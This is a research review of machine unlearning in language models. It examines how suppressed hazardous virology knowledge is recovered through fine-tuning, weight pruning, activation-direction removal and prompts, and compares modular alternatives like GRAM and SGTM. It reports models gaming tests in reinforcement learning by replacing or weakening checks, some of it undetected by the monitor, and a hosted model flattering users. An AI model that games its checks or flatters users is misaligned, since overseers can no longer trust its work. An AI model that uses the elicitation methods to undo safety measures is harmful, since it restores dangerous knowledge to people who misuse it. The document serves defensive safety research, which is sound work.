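Training on ten retain-set examples restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, 66% for NPO and 80% for DPO, and lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. Training on a thousand such examples restored all the lost accuracy for every method.

The ten examples that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated shared the test's field and format, since they were multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from general biology papers. But RMU's gain of 31.7 points corresponds to about 400 of the 1,273 biology questions, and ten questions on general biology can't contain the answers to those. The five forget-set examples are weaker evidence because they come from the hazardous material itself. Feng and colleagues cite the 62.4% as a retain-set result,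 but the original table lists it under the forget set.

Some of the paper's other experiments involve no retraining. Setting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights to zero raised its biology score to 54.0%, and deleting weights is unlikely to have taught the model virology. Removing one direction per layer from the activations brought the score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score, although finding those directions required the original model.

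An optimised prompt of about a hundred tokens also raised RMU's score, to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues object that the prompt itself could contain the answers, because it can hold about 1,500 bits and encoding the answers to 55% of the questions takes only about 1,430. To test this, they trained a copy of a small Llama model to memorise the WMDP biology questions and optimised a prompt on that copy. The same prompt raised the unmodified model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may only have made that model better at multiple-choice tests, but the RMU prompt result is still less convincing than the results from deleting weights or retraining on ten examples.

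### From edited weights to adapters

Unlike adapter training, RMU and NPO can change some or all of the weights that store the facts. If knowledge survives these methods, there is little reason to expect an adapter to remove it more effectively. Recovery may be slower with an adapter, however, because a merged adapter with large updates across many layers might take more training to cancel than RMU's edit to a few layers.

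Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, provide the most direct measurements for adapters because they trained the suppression with LoRA. They retrained eleven suppressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a fixed, modest budget and averaged the change in accuracy over WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They also used the size of the loss gradients to measure how much each method had changed the model's sensitivity to hazardous text and to general text.

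| Effect of the suppression | Methods | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any change | Three, including ATU | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on hazardous text, little on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on general text too | Gradient ascent with and without a retain loss, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Further training restored 27.4 points of the score lost under RMU. RMU had lowered the original score by 48.4%, while the methods whose scores fell to the level of guessing had lowered it by 55% to 59%. The original average was therefore roughly 56% to 61%, and RMU's loss was 27 to 29 points, so further training restored nearly all of it.

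The models in the last row had collapsed, which can look like resistance to retraining. Their perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, was a hundred to a thousand times the original model's. Researchers can easily mistake a broken model for a secure one if their robustness test doesn't include a score for general ability.

These figures alone don't show how much of the gain is recovery and how much is new learning. Training LoRA adapters to suppress the knowledge and then applying the T and V split would settle this with fairly little work.

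### Is the knowledge behind a refusal?

In 2026, an independent researcher examined why suppressed knowledge comes back, using six published models made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different unlearning methods. These were edited models, not separate adapters. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

The first hypothesis was that unlearning hides knowledge behind the mechanism that makes chat models refuse harmful requests. Earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, so removing that direction should restore the answers. The researcher tested each candidate direction on harmful requests not used to find it, and compared it with random directions and a control direction built the same way.

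Only ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, allowed a clean test of the hypothesis. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 98% to 0%, but the biology score did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any gain larger than 1.4 points. Refusal and unlearning therefore seem to be separate in that model. The hypothesis remains open for the other five models because some had largely stopped refusing and others produced text too broken to judge.

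The researcher got much better results by removing a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous prompts. RMU rose from 28.0% to 53.9% and ILU-RMU from 34.3% to 57.9%, while MMLU stayed flat. Control directions had no significant effect.

The other hypothesis was that fine-tuning on unrelated data is enough to bring suppressed knowledge back. The researcher trained all six models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and trained the original Llama model the same way as a matched control. In the table, IDK-AP is a method that trains a model to answer "I don't know".

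| Method | WMDP biology, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU, a variant of NPO | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

Mathematics problems contain no virology, so training on them is very unlikely to have retaught the suppressed knowledge. The RMU model regained 92% of what it had lost, even though its MMLU score fell slightly.

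The researcher sets the last row aside because general ability rose along with the biology score. That is right for judging whether the method had suppressed virology in particular. But I think the row is evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, because the training supplied neither the biology nor most of what MMLU tests.

The multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge returned. After removing the second kind of direction, the researcher read samples of the models' written answers where the choice had changed. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, it contradicted the answer, made no sense or gave no support. The rates for answers that had been correct all along were not much higher, at 63% and 60%, so much of the incoherence comes from the unlearning itself. A smaller check after the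 mathematics training found a similar pattern. NPO and NPO-ILU wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores are weak evidence of what anyone could get out of them.

### Which data undo the suppression

Training on unrelated text doesn't always bring suppressed knowledge back. In a 2026 conference paper, *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned suppressed versions of Zephyr-7B on up to 500 passages of Wikipedia text. The NPO model's biology score rose to 60.2%, but the RMU model's reached only 31.5%. The RMU score is hard to reconcile with the mathematics result for RMU, though the base models differed and the training runs probably did too.

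The format of the data explains part of these differences. Tian and Zhou point out that Łucki and colleagues retrained on multiple-choice questions, while Tian and Zhou used plain documents, like the ones RMU trains on. Feng and colleagues tested every combination of the two formats for unlearning and retraining, and found that retraining usually takes fewer examples when the formats match. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Pal (2025) compared twelve methods and found that their vulnerability to training on the forgotten subject differs substantially from their vulnerability to training on other subjects.

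Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence structure matters more than subject in relearning. They taught Llama-2-7B the TOFU authors, made it unlearn ten of them by training its parameters, and then tested it on those ten authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names.

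Training on the full-name questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names than training on the questions about the same authors. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, the full-name questions recovered names within a few steps, while the questions about the same authors recovered none even after many. The team counted an answer only if it contained the exact full name, which a model is unlikely to guess. With SCRUB, another unlearning method, the full-name questions restored the forgotten names completely.

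They also reanalysed an earlier benchmark in which recovery had been attributed to shared subject matter, but the more relevant data sets had been given more training steps. When every data set had the same number of steps and each model was judged at its best step, the advantage of the relevant data sets largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum"-style filler text did about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

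This fits the idea of a shared switch, if the switch responds partly to the form of a question. It also complicates the low recovery rates that Deeb and Roger saw for facts taught by fine-tuning. TOFU's facts about fictional authors were also taught that way, yet here they came back after being unlearned with gradient ascent. Recovery depends on how far the developer pushes the unlearning and which data the tester chooses, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

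### Unlearning that resists fine-tuning

Developers can try to make the suppression harder to train away. In the simplest proposal, Yoon and colleagues rephrase the forget set in many sentence structures before unlearning. They report that this consistently reduces how much knowledge returns when the model is later trained on harmless data, and that it also damages the model less.

Tian and Zhou go further with ALMPU, which simulates an attack during unlearning. Like RMU, it edits the model's own weights. It first picks the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that matter most for hazardous text. Training then alternates between updating the model with the RMU loss and, with the model frozen, adjusting small vectors added to the chosen heads' outputs to bring back the original answers. These vectors simulate the attack, so the model should learn to suppress the knowledge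 even when they are present. The paper describes the RMU step as not involving the vectors, but then they could never affect the weights, so presumably they stay active during that step.

They retrained each model on up to 50 samples from the forget set. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology, converted from the error rates they report. The original model scored 64.6%.

| Method | Before | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
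|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.9 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 30.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 29.1 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| ALMPU | 29.9 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 45.4 | 57.8 |

ALMPU clearly slowed recovery at 10 or 20 samples, but training on 50 restored 80% of the lost accuracy. Needing 50 documents is not much of an obstacle for anyone who holds the weights. On the Wikipedia text, ALMPU did no better than plain RMU, with 31.9% after 500 passages.

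The effect on general ability is unknown, because Tian and Zhou report no MMLU score or similar measure. The model can't have been damaged beyond repair, since its biology score recovered to 57.8%, but it may have lost considerable ability in other areas.

Other hardened methods have also done poorly when testers searched thoroughly for ways around them. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text so that fine-tuning has less information to use. They tried many training settings on a model supplied by the method's inventors, and the best settings recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. They also note that another method, Tampering Attack Resistance, is vulnerable to fine-tuning that changes only a small set of parameters, as LoRA does. A defence that holds against one training setup may fail against another,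 so test results depend heavily on how hard the tester tried.

None of these tests of hardened methods included detaching a suppression adapter, and ALMPU doesn't use one. Detaching a hardened adapter would restore the original model, just as detaching any other adapter would, so hardening can help only if the developer also merges the adapter into the model and keeps the original base weights private.

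## Adapters that hold the hazardous knowledge instead of hiding it

Detaching an adapter can also remove knowledge from a model, if the adapter is where the knowledge is stored. Yagnik and colleagues removed a model's test facts by subtracting the adapter through which it had learned them. A knowledge module like this doesn't have the weakness of a suppression adapter, which leaves the knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

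### LoRA on a filtered base

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published the most thorough test of this idea so far. They trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text, made up of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. The scientific papers in the general text were converted in the same way as the virology papers, so poor performance on virology couldn't be due merely to the format.

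In one of their methods, the researchers train the base model on the general text alone. They then freeze it and train a separate LoRA adapter for each subject, using that subject's text mixed with general text. The adapters change the two matrices of each feed-forward network and have a rank of about 128, far higher than that of most suppression adapters described so far.

Detaching the virology adapter returns the base model exactly to its state before training on the virology papers. Detaching a suppression adapter also restores the base exactly, but here this helps the developer because the base contains nothing from those papers to uncover. Someone can still teach the base virology.

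The type of module hardly matters. In models with 100 million parameters, replacing the LoRA adapters with small feed-forward networks of the same size gave similar results. Changing the training procedure made a larger difference.

### Training the modules together with the model

The team's main proposal, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), trains the knowledge modules during pretraining instead of afterwards. Each layer's feed-forward network becomes the "core" and gets four small networks beside it, one for each subject. The layer returns

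h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ·Eᵢ(h_in)

Here Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and the switch mᵢ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. Each subject has about 49 million parameters of its own.

Gradient routing controls which parameters each piece of text can change. For a batch of virology text, the program turns on the virology module, which predicts the next token together with the core (which includes the attention layers and everything else the subjects share). The program then always updates the module, but updates the core only with probability p. The other three modules stay off and don't change.

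For each batch of general text, the program updates the core. For a fifth of these batches, it also turns on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with and without modules. After training, a developer can remove virology knowledge by setting the virology module's switch to zero in every layer or by deleting the module's weights.

With filtering, a host that wanted one version of the model with only general knowledge and four with one extra subject each would have to train five models. GRAM needs a single run, with the same computation as ordinary training, and its four modules can be combined freely to give 16 versions. LoRA on a filtered base takes equally little computation, but its adapters combine badly. With all four LoRA adapters on, performance fell in every category. GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, even though that combination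 never occurred in training.

### Measuring what a model has missed

The team measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicts text on that subject. Prediction loss, the usual measure, is hard to compare across subjects, so they converted it into a *compute ratio*. They trained a baseline model of the same size on all the data and recorded how its loss on each subject fell during training. A model's compute ratio on a subject is the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to reach the same loss, so a ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts the subject as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

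To calculate it, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss after s training steps and solve it for s:

L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−α),  s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio of a model with loss ℓ is s(ℓ) divided by s at the finished baseline's loss. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, a model whose loss is 5% above the baseline's has a compute ratio of (1/1.05)¹⁰, or about 0.61. A small difference in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in training compute.

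A model can predict much of a virology paper using ordinary English and general science, which it learns from other text. Even a perfectly filtered model therefore scores well above zero, so a ratio of 0.61 doesn't mean that a model has 61% of the knowledge. It is more useful to compare that ratio with the filtered model's.

### Forgetting before and after elicitation

To try to elicit the removed knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned each 800-million-parameter model on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject (1.3% of that subject's training text), making up to 200 passes over the sample.

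MaxEnt, the suppression method used for comparison, makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. For each version, it started from a separate copy of the baseline that had learned everything and edited all the copy's weights. It is therefore not a suppression adapter, and it could change the weights that stored the knowledge.

Before elicitation, all four methods performed worse on the removed subjects. Afterwards, the MaxEnt models recovered nearly to the all-data baseline, while GRAM and LoRA stayed near the filtered models. With their modules on, GRAM and LoRA had compute ratios of about 0.98 and 0.95 on virology, so the modules had learned the subject nearly as well as the baseline.

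The team's smaller experiment gives exact figures for the same comparison. It used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics and models with 26 million parameters. Four topics, such as alien encounters, stood in for the hazardous subjects. To elicit each removed topic, the team used 128 short sequences from it. The table shows compute ratios, so lower is better in the last two columns.

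| Method | What learned the four topics | Other stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Nothing | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | Mainly the modules | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | The adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | All the weights, later edited | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Elicitation raised the filtered model's ratio by 0.09. That model had never trained on the removed topics, so this gain must come from new learning. GRAM and LoRA gained about as much. MaxEnt gained 0.14 and ended 0.11 above the filtered model, so much of what it regained had probably still been in its weights. The difference is well outside the reported margins of error, although each figure comes from only three training runs.

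LoRA's low scores on the removed topics are weaker evidence of successful removal than they seem, because it also scored low on the other stories. Its base received less general training because the adapters had to be trained within the same budget. The problem was most severe in *DEMix*, an older modular design without a shared core. It scored 0.26 on the removed topics and 0.25 on the other stories, so it had hardly learned anything.

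The models also write recognisably different stories. In one test prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside. The baseline continues with a spaceship and a green alien. GRAM, with its alien module deleted, continues with tiny robots working in the fields. In the MaxEnt model's version, Samuel finds a humming pantry. GRAM and the MaxEnt model both avoid aliens, so a reader can't tell from the output which one still contains knowledge about them.

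The same is true of a finer test on the 800-million-parameter models. The team measured how much removing virology worsened each model's prediction of each token in a sentence about how herpes viruses lie dormant. With filtering, GRAM, LoRA and MaxEnt, predictions got worse mainly on technical terms such as "latency" and "viral", and only the elicitation test separated MaxEnt from the other three.

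### How much the core may learn

Roland and colleagues set p to 0.5 for the 800-million-parameter models, so the core learned directly from about half of the virology batches. Deleting a GRAM module is therefore less exact than detaching a LoRA adapter, and the evidence that it removes the knowledge comes from the elicitation test.

They used the children's stories to measure the effect of p. At p = 0, where text on the four topics never changes the core, the ratio on removed topics was 0.69 before elicitation and 0.78 after. At p = 1, where this text always changes the core, the ratio was 0.89 before and 0.97 after. The p = 1 model still had a deletable module for each topic, but its core had learned the material too. After elicitation, it performed about as well on the removed topics as the MaxEnt model. This is good evidence that a module protects against recovery only to the extent that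 the rest of the network hasn't learned the same material.

Isolation lowers performance, however. At p = 0, the ratio on the other stories was 0.90, compared with 0.97 at p = 1, and the ratio on a topic with its module switched on was 0.88, compared with 1.04. Text about aliens evidently also contains information that is useful elsewhere, and a strictly isolated core doesn't learn it.

A developer can also run a knowledge module at partial strength by multiplying its output by a number t between 0 and 1. In the 800-million-parameter models, performance on the module's subject rose steadily from its level with the module removed (t = 0) to about the baseline's level (t = 1), while general performance stayed flat. Turning up a suppression adapter instead reduces what the model can answer.

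### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the result depends on size, the team trained models with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters and with 2 and 5 billion. The amount of general text grew from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and text on the four subjects always totaled 1% of that amount. At every size, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

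GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every model size. For all three, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, so they lagged further behind a baseline of the same size. The team suspects that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while large ones also learn specialised facts found only in the removed text. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

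Resistance to elicitation also grew with model size, partly because of how the test was designed. The elicitation sample stayed at about 0.5 million tokens, which was about 22% of the text available on each subject for the smallest model but 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a fixed amount of text gets relatively less from a larger model, but one who can collect more text may not be held back much.

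The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and the scaling test didn't include MaxEnt. GRAM's score on the retained subject also jumped at 5 billion parameters, which the team attributes to a change in how they combined gradients at that size. They measured prediction loss throughout and didn't test whether a model could answer WMDP questions. They also don't know how chat training would affect the separation between the core and its modules.

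### SGTM and the time to relearn

An earlier method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), reserves part of an ordinary network instead of adding modules. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology knowledge to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The training rules depend on each article's label.

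| Text | Network used for the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | All of it | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved part | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | All of it | All |

The first rule keeps labelled biology out of the shared weights. The second rule trains the model on other subjects without the reserved part, because the developer will set that part to zero at the end. Most articles on other subjects went into the unlabelled group, so the model also trained with the shared and reserved parts together.

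SGTM improves on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the approach in a transformer with 28 million parameters. Gradient Routing blocks gradients as they pass through a layer's activations. This also disturbs the gradients for earlier layers and still lets biology text change some of the shared weights. SGTM calculates all gradients normally, then discards those for the shared weights just before the update.

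Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on equal parts biology and other text. They counted the steps each model took to predict biology as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. For comparison, they applied RMU, which edits a model's own weights, to a model that had learned biology.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
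| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Recovery after SGTM took seven times as many steps as after RMU. More importantly, restoring biology in the SGTM model took as much text as teaching it to a model trained on data filtered to exclude biology articles, which meets the definition of removal. Biology makes up 3.7% of the training text, or about 137 million tokens. Relearning it took two thirds of that amount in the SGTM model and less than a tenth in the RMU model.

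A model that has become worse at everything might also relearn slowly, and SGTM reduced general performance by an amount equivalent to about 5% of the training computation. To check whether this explained the slow relearning, the team also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when general performance matched SGTM's. In the later stages, SGTM recovered at about the same rate as the model trained without biology articles, so lower general performance doesn't explain most of the slow relearning.

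### When half the labels are missing

Filtering and routing both require the developer to identify which text is hazardous. A developer can't read billions of documents, and automatic classifiers make mistakes. Harmless-looking documents may also contain hazardous passages.

Missing labels are a serious problem for filtering because any hazardous document without a label stays in the training data. In Roland and colleagues' models with 400 million parameters, each subject had about 20 million tokens. If half the virology tokens are unlabelled, filtering removes 10 million and the model trains on the other 10 million. LoRA on a filtered base fails in the same way, because the base also trains on the unlabelled half, and detaching the adapter doesn't remove what the base learned from that half.

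When the team removed half of all labels, deleting all four subjects gave these compute ratios:

| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | not given | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

GRAM added a rule that unlabelled text activates and updates the core and every module. The core therefore trained on the same 10 million unlabelled virology tokens as the filtered model, plus about half of the labelled ones, because p was again 0.5. Despite this extra virology training, GRAM did much worse than the filtered model on virology once its modules were removed.

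These scores were measured before elicitation, so they may overstate how much GRAM removed. If the core kept traces of the virology it had seen, fine-tuning could recover more of it than you would expect from the 0.60.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the remaining part of the network learns from unlabelled text. They trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could change any weight. After the reserved part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The remaining weights had therefore learned as much Spanish as ordinary training on 0.7% of the unlabelled text would provide, whereas with filtering the figure is 100% by definition.

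This share, called leakage, stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The exact values may be too low, because deleting part of a network can make certain words extremely improbable even if the model retains knowledge of them. The team corrected for this in its other tests by adjusting the output scores, but not in the leakage measurements.

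### Absorption

The proposed explanation is *absorption*. Once labelled text has made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology text tends to strengthen that module and has less effect on the core. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives the intuition that storing a fact twice doesn't help a model that can already use the copy in the module.

A simple calculation shows how this could work for a new fact. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is c·1 + m·3, where c is a weight in the core and m is a weight in the module. The factors 1 and 3 represent how strongly the core and module already respond to virology. Both weights start at zero, and each gradient step changes them in proportion to these factors, so m grows three times as fast as c. When the score reaches 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the right answer over a wrong one,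 the core supplies 0.3 and the module 2.7.

Deleting the module leaves a score of 0.3, or 57% confidence. Without a module, the core would have had to learn the full score of 3, and its confidence would have stayed at 95%. Adam, the type of optimizer used for GRAM, makes the updates to different weights about equally large, which weakens the effect. The core would then supply 0.75 of the score, leaving 68% confidence after deletion.

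A module that already stores the fact can also limit how much the core changes. If the module alone assigns the right answer 95% probability, the error that drives learning is 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the core changes only a tenth as much. The whole update shrinks, but the core's share of it may stay the same, so this isn't quite absorption.

Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for absorption by comparing the sizes of gradients, relative to the weights they would change, in their English and Spanish model. Without masking, Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the reserved part than in the rest, and English text did the reverse. But this model had trained with perfect labels, so the measurement doesn't show what happens while a model is learning from badly labelled text. The difference was also small in the shared weights, where Spanish and English produced relative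 gradients of similar size. The team concedes that the direction of the gradients probably matters as well as their size.

Nardo also points to an experiment in the original gradient-routing work that sent only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "COVID" and "RNA", to a reserved part of the network. Deleting that part raised the prediction loss by 0.182 on virology text and by 0.032 on general text. Predictions on virology text got worse even for tokens outside the list, so the reserved part had learned more about virology than the 20 tokens covered.

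A reader of Nardo's post objected that gradients passing back through the module could cause earlier layers to learn the same material. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by discarding those gradients, but it can still happen with unlabelled text. The low leakage suggests that the effect is slight in small models. Roland and colleagues used larger models, but they treat absorption as a hypothesis and haven't tested it directly.

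Most of these tests removed labels at random, so the labelled half resembled the unlabelled half. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text. It might recognise influenza papers but overlook an old laboratory manual, and a module trained on those papers may not absorb the manual's contents. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

SGTM's Wikipedia test is somewhat closer to real conditions, because its labelling errors came from labelling whole articles by subject. Medical articles, for example, contain a lot of biology. The SGTM model predicted biology worse than the model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles, although the SGTM model had trained on all four. It also predicted the three related subjects better than that model.

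### Missing labels and suppression adapters

Training a suppression adapter also requires labels, because they determine the forget set. Randomly missing labels probably do little harm to the suppression. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with a random 5% of the usual WMDP forget set. With enough passes over this sample, the model's score on hazardous questions fell almost as far as it did with the whole set.

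Damage to the forget documents also seems to matter little. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid randomly chosen tokens in every forget document before applying RMU or NPO to the same model. Unlearning worked about as well as with intact documents until they hid more than roughly 30% of the tokens. Rewriting the documents with a language model also made little difference.

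Both results come from edits to the model's own weights, but they are consistent with what a suppression adapter has to do. The adapter only has to learn to recognise virology and interfere, and a modest sample of virology papers may be enough to teach it that. A filter has to catch nearly every document, because each one it misses can teach the model something. Suppression therefore tolerates random label errors far better than filtering, but it is easier to undo.

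An adapter may not suppress a topic that is entirely missing from the forget set. Suppose the forget set covers human viruses but omits a group of animal viruses that the base model also knows about. The adapter may generalise to them because the texts share so much vocabulary. If it doesn't, the base model answers questions about them as before, even with the adapter on. The UUE adapter has a similar built-in limitation, since it can't change activations that have no component in its permitted directions.

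The problem could be worse if the overlooked hazardous texts end up in the retain set, because the retain loss would then train the adapter to preserve the model's behaviour on them. No published study appears to have tested a separate suppression adapter with a whole topic unlabelled, so it is unknown how far such an adapter generalises.

### Routing after pretraining

GRAM and SGTM have to start before the model learns the hazardous material, so they cannot be used on a model that is already trained. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply routing to a finished model in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, but for new behaviour it learns in further training. Their method, GRAFT, targets reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing its task properly.

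GRAFT freezes the base weights and adds two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checks the model's attempts at a task for cheating. If it detects any, training updates only the adapter that will be deleted. Otherwise, training updates both. The model also trains on some exercises where cheating is impossible, using only the adapter it will keep, so that this adapter works by itself.

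In one test, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return both its solution and the code that checks it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, which the monitor detected, or by deleting the rule against using a number twice, which the monitor never detected. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the check and learned to delete the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT and both adapters on, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but deleting one adapter reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. The model's rate of honest solutions was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

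The result is relevant to missing labels because this monitor had a systematic blind spot. However, the model may never have learned the undetected trick because the detected one already earned full reward. A model trained on a fixed collection of virology papers doesn't determine its own training data in this way. Ward and colleagues also found only weak evidence for absorption. In exploratory tests on small models, gradient sizes didn't clearly separate the two adapters as they had for SGTM.

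In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter only on examples of an unwanted trait. They freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on data that shows both wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The researchers then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

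One of the nine tests involved a skill the model didn't have. The training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8 and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". The aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without learning to write in the cipher. Ordinary training taught the model some of the cipher, though the decoded French remained poor even after 50,000 examples. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French and didn't reliably learn the cipher. Averaged over all nine tests, the method suppressed unwanted traits better than its competitors, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much. Stronger suppression also tended to weaken the wanted trait more.

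Both methods can keep a newly trained skill out of the part that the developer releases. Whether they also affect what the base could already do is a separate question, which a second GRAFT experiment tested. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming tasks, half of which contained cheating, with only a fifth of the cheating labelled. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. Qwen3-32B without this training cheated on about 30% of them, as did a version trained only on honest examples. The GRAFT model never cheated, although this was a single training run.

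The base weights were frozen, so the drop from 30% to zero must come from the adapter that GRAFT keeps. For this older tendency, that adapter works as a suppression adapter, and detaching it would bring the cheating back.

The same limit applies to hazardous knowledge. If a developer attached a new module to a finished model and trained it on virology papers, the model would already predict much of their content. The module would mainly learn what the model didn't know, and deleting the module would leave the model with all the virology it knew before.

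## What recoverable knowledge means for releasing model weights

A developer who finds hazardous knowledge in a finished model can't move it into a removable module, but can suppress it with an adapter. Whether that is good enough depends mainly on who controls the adapter.

### One adapter in two settings

A company that runs a model with a suppression adapter on its own servers can turn the adapter off for approved users. It can also respond quickly to mistakes. If the adapter worsens the model's answers to ordinary biology homework questions, the company can switch it off within minutes or return to the previous week's version.

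Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give an example of why the ability to roll back a model matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the update made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August, OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people download over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If testers found a similar problem in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop distributing it but couldn't take back the copies people had already downloaded.

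Anyone who downloads a model's weights with a separate suppression adapter can run the model without the adapter. Merging the adapter into the base weights before release removes that option, but further training can still undo the suppression. Casper and colleagues note that developers of methods designed to resist such training often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, while other teams have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most.

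### Adapters as access control

Hosts can also use adapters to hold knowledge. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for organisations whose staff are allowed to read different documents. The organisation groups its documents by who has access and trains one LoRA adapter on each group, keeping the base weights frozen. For each question, a small retrieval model ranks the adapters by relevance, and the system skips any the user isn't allowed to use. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs, but only the cardiologist's answer draws on patient records.

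They tested the design on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group and having the models predict the second half of a page from the first. With all the adapters available, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 2.4, roughly equivalent to choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. Without the adapter for that site, perplexity rose to 15.2. If the organisation has to delete a document, it retrains only the affected adapter, which takes up to 80 times less computation than retraining on the whole collection.

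As with any knowledge module, the guarantee covers only knowledge the adapter added. A public base model is unlikely to contain a hospital's private records, but it almost certainly contains some knowledge of virology.

If a software error stops a suppression adapter from loading, users get the hazardous knowledge, whereas the same error with a knowledge adapter leaves them with a less informed model. A host that relies on suppression should therefore refuse requests whenever the adapter is missing. It also has to protect the base weights from theft, because a thief could run them without the adapter, just as someone who downloaded them could.

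### Filtering documents before training

A developer who plans to publish weights can keep hazardous text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter that removed text related to biological threats.

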